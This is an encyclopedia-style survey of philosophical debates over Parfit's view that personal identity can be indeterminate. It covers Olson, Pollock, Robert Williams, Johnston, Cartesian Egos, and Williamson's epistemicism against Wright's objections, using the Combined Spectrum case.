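Olson (1997) raises a related difficulty in *Relativism and Persistence* for philosophers who make survival depend on how we think and speak. He calls them relativists and counts Parfit among them, along with Peter Unger, who thinks that how much tampering with the brain a person could survive depends partly on our conventions. Suppose one speaker truly says that Jane perished in an operation, and another, with different conventions, truly says that she did not. How people speak cannot keep Jane alive, so relativists must explain how both statements can be true.

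This challenge, as it stands, does not apply to Parfit. Olson takes him to hold that both descriptions are correct, but Parfit says that neither is true in the central cases, so he has no contradiction to explain.

Olson also asks which word in "Jane perished" would be vague if the vagueness lay in our language. The one who goes in and the one who comes out are both plainly persons. If identity itself were vague, that would seem to be vagueness in the world again. The remaining possibility is that "Jane" could refer to several beings, and our concept of a person might count only some of them as persons.

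In the example above, this would mean that 21 candidates, sharing all their cells and thoughts, lie on the operating table before the surgeons begin. In case 50, eleven of them survive and ten do not. Olson objects that such a view implies that there are far more people than we thought, and that I cannot find out which of them I am. Each of the others has the same thoughts as I do and presumably believes that he can survive exactly what I can, but most of them are wrong.

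One could reply that "I" refers ambiguously to all of them. Olson answers that "I could not survive this" would then be at best half right. That is a problem for a relativist, who wants speakers to be wholly right about their own conditions of survival, but not for Parfit, who wants "I will survive" to be neither true nor false in case 50. The large number of candidates is harder to accept. Lewis answers that in everyday life we count people as one when they share most of their parts. Mark Johnston objects on moral grounds to "personites", which are like persons but shorter-lived. If they existed, he argues, they would have the same moral status as persons, which he thinks untenable. Kowalczyk (2022) replies in *Johnston versus Johnston* that a plausible ethical theory is possible even if personites exist.

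Parfit could avoid the crowd by denying that persons, strictly speaking, exist. Olson compares persons to armies. If there are really only soldiers and equipment, Canadian and American law may differ over whether an army survives the replacement of all its soldiers, without either being mistaken. But in *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit says we should admit that nations exist, and that we, who are persons, exist too.

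### Does vagueness explain emptiness?

The 21 sharpenings explain why neither answer is true in case 50. To explain why someone without an answer would not be missing anything, Parfit also needs the Reductionist claim that all the sharpenings describe the same events.

A question can also leave nothing to find out when no vagueness is involved. Parfit imagines knowing that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learning that they form a copse. He would learn something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the hill, even though the trees may be a clear example of a copse. He thinks the same is true of persons in ordinary life. "Will it be me?" nearly always has an answer, but somebody who knew all the physical and psychological facts would already know what was going to happen.

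Pollock (2022), in *Death by Redescription*, argues that Parfit leaves a gap here. Parfit claims that identity is indeterminate when questions about survival are empty, but philosophers traditionally attribute the indeterminacy in sorites puzzles to vagueness, which Pollock says Parfit avoids discussing. Pollock connects the two using Sider's notion of a nonsubstantive question. Roughly, a question is nonsubstantive if its answer depends on which of several candidate meanings we give our words, and none of these meanings matches the divisions in nature better than the others. Such a question can have either a determinate or an indeterminate answer.

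The result is that it is always an empty question whether a person persists, which is more radical than Parfit's original claim about the central cases. In case 10, for example, I survive on all 21 sharpenings, but another community might use "same person" so strictly that I would survive only up to case 5, and their meaning might match nature just as well as ours. Stricter meanings might be more natural because they demand more continuity, but Pollock replies that the strictest meaning would then be the most natural, and it would be substantively true that I survive only in the first case, where the surgeons do nothing.

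Parfit had already moved some way in this direction, concluding in *The unimportance of identity* that in all cases, once we know the other facts, questions about our identity are "merely questions about language". Parfit and Pollock agree that even case 0 raises an empty question if a question is empty whenever its answer would add nothing to those facts. If an empty question must also lack a true answer, only the central cases raise one. Vagueness explains why those cases have no true answer, but Reductionism has to explain the rest.

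### Caring about indeterminate survival

Robert Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, asks how someone should make decisions when her survival is indeterminate. He borrows an example from Peter van Inwagen, in which a person called Alpha enters a machine, a person called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. A broker offers Alpha an investment. If she pays 100 dollars now, Omega will receive 10,000 dollars, but Alpha must give up a party. Alpha cares only about herself. She values her life before the machine at −100, the years after it at +100, the riches at +100 and the party at +10.

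| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha | With concern for Omega scaled by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 | +40 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 | −20 |

The first two columns imply opposite choices, and neither describes the case correctly. On Parfit's view, Alpha should ignore identity and care about Omega in proportion to their psychological connectedness. If that is 0.7, Omega's years and riches, worth 200 in all, count for 140. Investing is then worth +40, so Alpha should invest.

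Robert Williams accepts this advice but, unlike Parfit, he assumes that identity is what matters. He shows what combining the two requires. Let *s* be the value of Alpha's life up to the machine, *g* the value of what comes afterwards, *d* the degree of connectedness, and *c* Alpha's degree of belief that Omega is Alpha. On Parfit's advice, investing is worth *s* + *dg*. For someone who cares only about herself, it is worth *c*(*s* + *g*) + (1 − *c*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* + *cg*. If *g* is not zero, the two values are equal only when *c* = *d*. On Lewis's theory of persons, *d* is also the degree to which it is determinate that Omega is Alpha, measured by the proportion of sharpenings on which this is true.

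In case 50 of the earlier example, that proportion is 11/21, so I should be about 52% confident that the person who wakes up will be me. Robert Williams interprets such a number as the confidence that God would have. On this reading, unlike with ordinary uncertainty, someone who knew everything would still be about 52% confident, which fits Parfit's claim that there is nothing left to find out.

On the standard version of supervaluationism, by contrast, one should have zero confidence in any statement that is not true on every sharpening. A selfish patient would then care fully about the person in case 40 and not at all about the person in case 41. Gustafsson discusses a proposal with the opposite effect, that I have reason for concern whenever it is not false that the future person is me. I would then be fully concerned in case 60, where I survive on one sharpening, and not at all in case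 61. Gustafsson objects that prudence is concern for oneself, not for everyone who is not definitely someone else. Both policies make an arbitrary line matter greatly, which Parfit considers irrational. Robert Williams's policy avoids this, but only by letting truth come in degrees, so that "it will be me" is slightly more than half true in case 50 instead of neither true nor false.

His reconciliation also requires determinacy and connectedness to match throughout the range, and in the example they do not. If psychological connections disappear at the same rate as cells, 70% of them remain in case 30, yet the person who wakes up is me on every sharpening. To make the two match, we would have to spread the possible last cases evenly across the whole range. It would then be slightly indeterminate whether I survive even case 1.

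Johnston defends the importance of identity in another way. He agrees with Parfit that in fission my relation to each of the resulting people contains what matters. But he denies that this shows that identity is not what matters, because it is indeterminate whether I am either of them. He explains, in a passage quoted in *Johnston on Fission* (Garrett 2004), that our special concern for ourselves presupposes that identity is determinate and that only one future person will continue our mental life. When these presuppositions fail, he thinks, it is reasonable to extend our concern to the resulting people, but this does not show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life.

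Parfit finds the distinction implausible. If it would matter greatly that I was determinately dead, he asks, why would it not matter that I was not determinately alive? Garrett adds that Johnston gives no reason to treat having a single successor as a presupposition of our concern rather than as something that normally accompanies it. He also points out that indeterminate identity typically involves something missing, whereas in fission everything is present twice. Case 50 is therefore a better example of indeterminacy, but it is less clear how Johnston's extension would work there. About half of what normally supports our concern is gone, so the natural extension seems to be partial concern, as Robert Williams recommends.

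This dispute rests on a disagreement about what makes a fact important. Parfit argues that if identity just consists in other facts, only those other facts can matter, since otherwise we would be treating a fact as important because it makes a certain word correct. Johnston replies that the lower-level facts may matter because they make up something important, and that Parfit's principle would imply that nothing matters if everything consists in the movements of particles. Parfit answers that his principle is about a closer relation, which is partly conceptual. Someone who knew the facts about continuity and understood the word "person" could work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out all the important facts about a person from the particles in this way.

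In *Survival by Redescription*, Hummel uses Johnston's line of thought to argue that death could be bad even if psychological connections matter and some of them remain. This may support ordinary fear in case 100, where I determinately die. It gives less guidance in case 50, where there is no determinate fact about whether I survive or die that could give the cells and memories their importance.

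The patient might instead ask whether to expect the pain. Parfit regards this as another way of asking who will feel it. Weber disagrees in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, where he bases anticipation on phenomenal continuity, the continuity of conscious experience, rather than on identity. On such a view, "Can I expect to feel this?" might have an answer in case 50 even if "Will it be me?" has none. But if phenomenal continuity also came in degrees, it could have borderline cases too.

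## Could there be a sharp borderline that nobody can know?

Parfit rejects a sharp borderline partly because nobody could have evidence of where it fell. But a borderline might exist without such evidence. Some people think that a soul, or some other further fact, would determine where it falls. Epistemicists think that the ordinary use of the words "same person" determines this, just as the use of "heap" determines the smallest number of grains that can make a heap. Several of Parfit's objections to souls don't apply to a borderline fixed by usage, so it needs separate discussion.

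### Cartesian Egos

Descartes believed he was a Cartesian Ego, a purely mental substance distinct from his brain and body. Parfit thinks this idea may well make sense, and he describes evidence that would have supported it. Suppose a Japanese woman seems to remember being a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and burying a bracelet, shaped like two fighting dragons, beside a particular megalith. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in earth untouched for at least 2,000 years. If most people could make such predictions, the predictions came true, and no physical link joined the earlier lives to the later ones, we might have to conclude that something purely mental carries memory between lives.

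This would be evidence that Egos exist, but not that their existence is all-or-nothing. Parfit looks for evidence of the second claim in brain damage and mental illness. Doctors might have found that every injury either left the patient's mental life essentially intact or replaced it with a completely new one, and that they could never produce a case in between. The operations in the Combined Spectrum would then have revealed a borderline, but partial memory loss counts against there being one.

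Some people who believe in Egos do not tie them to memory or character. On what Parfit calls the Featureless Cartesian View, your Ego might vanish while you are reading this sentence, and a new one might inherit all your memories and traits. Nobody would notice, not even the new Ego. Such an Ego could vanish between cases 53 and 54 without changing anything the surgeons observe. Parfit thinks it more plausible to call this version unintelligible, but he doesn't rely on that objection, or on the principle that only knowable things can be true. He holds that we have no reason to believe in Egos, just as we have no reason to believe in water-nymphs or unicorns.

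Other philosophers accept the further fact but deny that a person is an Ego, or anything else separate from a brain, a body and experiences. Parfit asks what the further fact could then consist in, and what could make it hold in one case and fail in the next. Harold Noonan, in the second edition of *Personal Identity*, describes the Simple View, on which one could answer "nothing" by treating the relation that unites a person's life as primitive, so that it has no analysis. This is consistent, but if identity does not consist in facts about cells and memories, it is unclear why it should survive the replacement of 53% of the cells and not of 54%.

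A further fact does not have to be sharp, either. *Parfit on Division*, a commentary on *Reasons and Persons*, reports Parfit's claim that everyone who rejects Reductionism denies that identity can be indeterminate, but says there seems to be no reason why they must. An Ego might fade, or a primitive relation might neither clearly hold nor clearly fail to hold. Parfit says that belief in determinate identity requires Egos whose existence is all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing existence is an extra assumption, which the evidence for reincarnation would not have supported.

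One argument for a sharp borderline does not depend on souls. On a strict reading of the slogan "no entity without identity", we can name a thing only if our criterion of identity for it gives a definite answer in every conceivable case. Nations fail this test, so by this test France does not exist. Anyone who accepts the test and is sure that persons exist must conclude that the criterion for persons draws a line somewhere in the Combined Spectrum. Parfit finds this even less plausible than Reductionism because nothing seems to determine where the line falls, though epistemicists propose something that could.

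### A line drawn by usage

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism. In *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a summary of his book, he holds that what a vague sentence says in a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. On his view, if someone takes a heap apart grain by grain, there is one grain whose removal leaves something that is not a heap. His theory is about vague words in general. If we apply it to "same person", there is a last case in which Parfit survives.

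Williamson argues that denying this leads to a contradiction. Parfit says that S(50), the statement "the person who wakes up in case 50 is Parfit", is neither true nor false. But it seems obvious that S(50) is true if and only if that person is Parfit, and false if and only if that person is not Parfit. If S(50) is not true, then the person is not Parfit. If S(50) is not false, then it is not the case that the person is not Parfit. Parfit would have to accept both conclusions, which contradict each other.

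Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, offers Parfit's side a way to avoid the contradiction. Perhaps "if and only if" means only that whenever one of the two statements is true, so is the other. When S(50) is neither true nor false, "S(50) is true" is false, so we cannot infer from S(50) not being true that the person is not Parfit. But then "it is true that I will survive" differs in meaning from "I will survive".

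Wright would not defend Parfit in this way. He thinks that competent speakers may disagree about a borderline case without either making a mistake. If neither verdict were true, both speakers would be wrong. So he prefers to say that a borderline case leaves the matter open and is compatible with either verdict. On this view, Parfit could still refuse to say who wakes up in case 50, but not on the grounds that neither answer is true.

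Williamson also has a more general reason for keeping classical logic. He thinks its simplicity, power and past success, and its fit with theories in other fields, give epistemicism an initial advantage over its rivals. Wright quotes him as saying that it would be sensible to keep the view even if we could find no fallacy in philosophical criticisms of it.

Epistemicists say we cannot know where such a line is because the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. Noonan gives the example of "tall". The word might actually mean "taller than 5 feet 11 inches", but if people had used it slightly differently, it would have meant "taller than 5 feet 11¼ inches". We would then have had the same grounds as we have now for thinking that the line was at 5 feet 11. So even if we guessed the right height, we would not know that it was right.

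Suppose our use of "same person" makes case 53 the last in which Parfit survives, but slightly different usage could easily have moved the line by up to two cases either way.

| Case | If the last case were 51 | Actual usage: the last case is 53 | If the last case were 55 | Can we know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Parfit | Parfit | Parfit | Yes |
| 52 | Someone else | Parfit | Parfit | No |
| 54 | Someone else | Someone else | Parfit | No |
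| 56 | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else | Yes |

S(52) is true, but if people had used "same person" slightly more strictly, it would have been false, and someone who believes it now would probably still have believed it. Their belief is not knowledge, because it could so easily have been false. Knowledge requires a margin for error, and case 52 is too close to the borderline to have one. The stricter usage would have changed only what the sentence meant. The same person would still have woken up with the same cells and memories.

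If usage could have put the last case anywhere from 40 to 60, we could not know the answer in cases 41 to 60. These are the same twenty cases that counted as indeterminate in the example with 21 sharpenings. The epistemicist adds that one of the 21 possible lines is the real one.

Epistemicism can therefore answer both of Parfit's reasons for rejecting a sharp borderline. It predicts that we could never have evidence of where the line is. It also allows neighbouring cases to differ only trivially, since removing one grain can make "heap" false without making any deep difference to the sand. If epistemicism is coherent, personal identity could also be determinate without the further fact that Parfit thinks it would need. Williamson holds that if two situations are exactly alike when described precisely, they are also alike when described in vague words. A Reductionist can agree, and say that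 the cells and memories, together with the meaning of "same person", settle who wakes up.

### Wright's challenge

Wright thinks epistemicists must give us some reason to believe in the sharp cutoffs and explain why we cannot find them. Besides the argument about truth, he considers one by Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist. In Sorensen's example, two exactly similar short people grow at the same rate, but one starts slightly earlier. It seems that whoever starts first must also become tall first. If so, there is a moment when one of them is tall and the other is not, and we can make the difference in their heights as small as we like by shortening the delay. The same argument would work for two similar patients whose surgeons replace their cells at the same rate.

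Wright rejects the premise that whoever starts first must finish first. He accepts it for evaporating water, because "contains no water" marks a precise end. But "is tall" is much vaguer than "has started to grow", so someone who starts growing slightly earlier need not become tall at a slightly earlier moment. "Is no longer Parfit" is vague in the same way, so this argument gives Parfit no independent reason to accept a borderline.

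Wright objects that a margin for error explains our ignorance of where the line is only while we rely on a particular method. Take a row of canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before. Nobody can tell by eye which is the last cane under six feet, but we can measure them, because we know exactly what "under six feet" means. Williamson must explain why we have nothing like a tape measure for vague words. In the Combined Spectrum, the patient already knows which cells the surgeons will replace and what the psychological effects will be, so more measurement would not help. The ignorance must come from our inability to know exactly which relation "same person" stands for.

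It is disputed whether Williamson can explain this. His explanation assumes that I do not know something if a small change in the use of my words would have made my belief false. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, describe beliefs that fail this condition but still seem to be knowledge. They also argue that even if the condition were correct, it would not show that we cannot know the cutoffs. Williamson cannot easily appeal instead to an ordinary margin for error, which concerns how things other than language could have been. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the case for such margins fails when the relevant quantity is the same in all nearby situations. The description of case 52 fixes the proportion of replaced cells, so only the meaning of "same person" seems left to vary.

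Sorensen has a different explanation, that a borderline statement may be true although nothing makes it true. His answer to Parfit's question about what could make the line fall just where it does would therefore be that nothing does, which is the kind of answer Parfit finds incredible. Williamson criticizes Sorensen's explanation in *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007).

Wright's most basic objection is that nothing in our attitudes, intentions or habits of speech seems able to select one exact boundary over another very close to it. Williamson replies that nobody has a worked-out theory of how use determines meaning, so it is unfair to demand one from epistemicists alone. Wright answers that epistemicists cannot even sketch how use could fix a boundary that speakers are unable to recognize. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, maintains that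 understanding what we say does not put us in a position to see whether it is true. That may be right, and it explains how a boundary could stay hidden, but it does not explain how our use of the words fixed that boundary.

Epistemicists might compare "same person" with "water", which had a definite meaning long before anyone knew water's chemical composition and could state that meaning. Wright thinks this comparison fails for most vague words. Speakers who use "water" for a natural kind intend to leave room for discoveries about what water is, but nobody who says "stand roughly here" expects a discovery about where "here" ends. "Same person" may be closer to "water" in this respect, because most of us believe that there is a deep fact about our own survival and intend to talk about it. But if there is no such fact, our intention to refer to it can't make the borderline fall at case 53 rather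 than case 54.

Another of Williamson's examples is similar to Parfit's central cases, which Parfit says we have not yet decided how to describe. Suppose we introduce the word "dommal" by stipulating only that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. We would naturally say that this leaves open whether cats are dommals, but Williamson's argument implies that there is an answer, and he accepts this. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a doctorate, and then adjourns. We would not conclude that the committee has already rejected Dr Smith.

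### One borderline or two

Brueckner objects that by rejecting one sharp borderline, Parfit commits himself to two. The first would fall between the last case in which the patient is determinately Parfit and the first in which this is indeterminate, and the second between the last indeterminate case and the first in which the patient is determinately someone else. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness. Parfit accepts that there is a problem and writes, "I do not know how to solve this problem." But he is sure it cannot show that there are no borderline cases.

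The usual response is that "determinately Parfit" is also vague, so there are borderline cases of borderline cases, and the range of borderline cases has no sharp edge at either end. But Brueckner can repeat the objection. We can call a case secure if S(n) is determinately true, determinately determinately true, and so on without end. Case 0 is secure and case 100 is not. If every case is either secure or not, there must be a last secure case, which would be a sharp line. To avoid this, Parfit can deny that every case is either secure or not, just as he denies that every S(n) is true or false. He can keep making such denials without contradiction, but he can never classify all the cases precisely.

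He might accept the two lines, which would be less troubling than a line between life and death, since each would only separate a definite answer from no answer. But he could not find them by experiment either, and it is hard to see what could determine where they fall except how we use our words. If usage can make case 40 the last determinate case, there seems to be no principled reason why it could not make case 53 the last case of survival. A critic who accepts two sharp lines therefore loses the best objection to epistemicism.

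Epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness without adding anything to their theory. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* sets out a framework in which a statement is definitely true if it is true at every "accessible" point. In our example, we can take these points to be the nearby usages. With a margin of two cases, we can know the statements up to S(51). But if the last case had been 51, we could have known them only up to S(49). So we can know S(50) and S(51), but we cannot know that we know them.

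Williamson counts higher-order vagueness as a disadvantage of many theories that rival epistemicism. This makes epistemicism more attractive by comparison, but it does not show that it is true. The same problem arises for heaps, and someone who finds it incredible that one grain makes the difference can treat the problem as an unsolved puzzle, as Parfit does.

### Would it matter where the line was?

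Noonan uses "Determinacy Thesis" for the claim that, whatever happens, each person alive tomorrow will definitely be me or definitely not be me. Its supporters argue that I can know my own identity over time from the inside, so persons must be radically different from bridges and clubs. Epistemicism also implies that there is an answer in every case, but for a reason that applies equally to bridges and clubs. On this view, I could not find out the answer in the central cases, from the inside or in any other way.

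The epistemic explanation, on which there is a sharp borderline that nobody can know, may also require several candidates for being the person, as the semantic explanation does. Noonan discusses an only partly successful transplant of Brown's brain into Robinson's body, after which it is unclear whether the patient who wakes up is Brown. He argues that both explanations require several overlapping beings where Brown is before the operation, including one that ends at the operation and one that continues in Robinson's body. On the semantic explanation, nothing settles which of these beings Brown's "I" refers to, whereas on the epistemic explanation it refers to exactly one of them, but Brown cannot know which.

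If epistemicism is right, a patient who expects the person in case 50 to be in agony faces ordinary uncertainty, because the pain either will be his or will not, and he does not know which. If he thinks the last case of survival is equally likely to be any case from 40 to 60, he should be 11/21, or about 52%, confident that the pain will be his. Robert Williams's account of indeterminate survival gives the same figure, but epistemicists hold that someone who knew everything would be certain whether the pain would be the patient's.

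Suppose an all-knowing adviser tells the patient that the last case in which he survives is case 53. If identity is what matters, he should be fully afraid of the pain in case 53 and feel no fear for himself in case 54. But the two operations are almost the same, and if people had used "same person" slightly more strictly, it would have been correct to say he dies in case 53 as well. Those stricter speakers would not be wrong about anything that happens to him. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to react so differently to the two cases if we had chosen the line ourselves, and it is hard to see why it would be more rational if we had drawn it unknowingly through our habits of speech.

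An epistemicist can reply that "Will it be me?" is a question about the patient, not about the English language, even though the meaning of the words depends on how people use them. On this view, Parfit would be wrong to think that someone who knew about the cells and memories, and understood the word "person", could work out the answer. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, traces much of the resistance to his view to a similar idea, that all truths are accessible from truths stated in a certain kind of language.

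If Williamson is right, the question in case 50 has a true answer that the patient doesn't know. But that answer involves no further difference in what the surgeons do or what anyone will feel. Parfit could then no longer call the question empty in his sense, though he could still deny that the answer gives the patient a reason for fear or relief.
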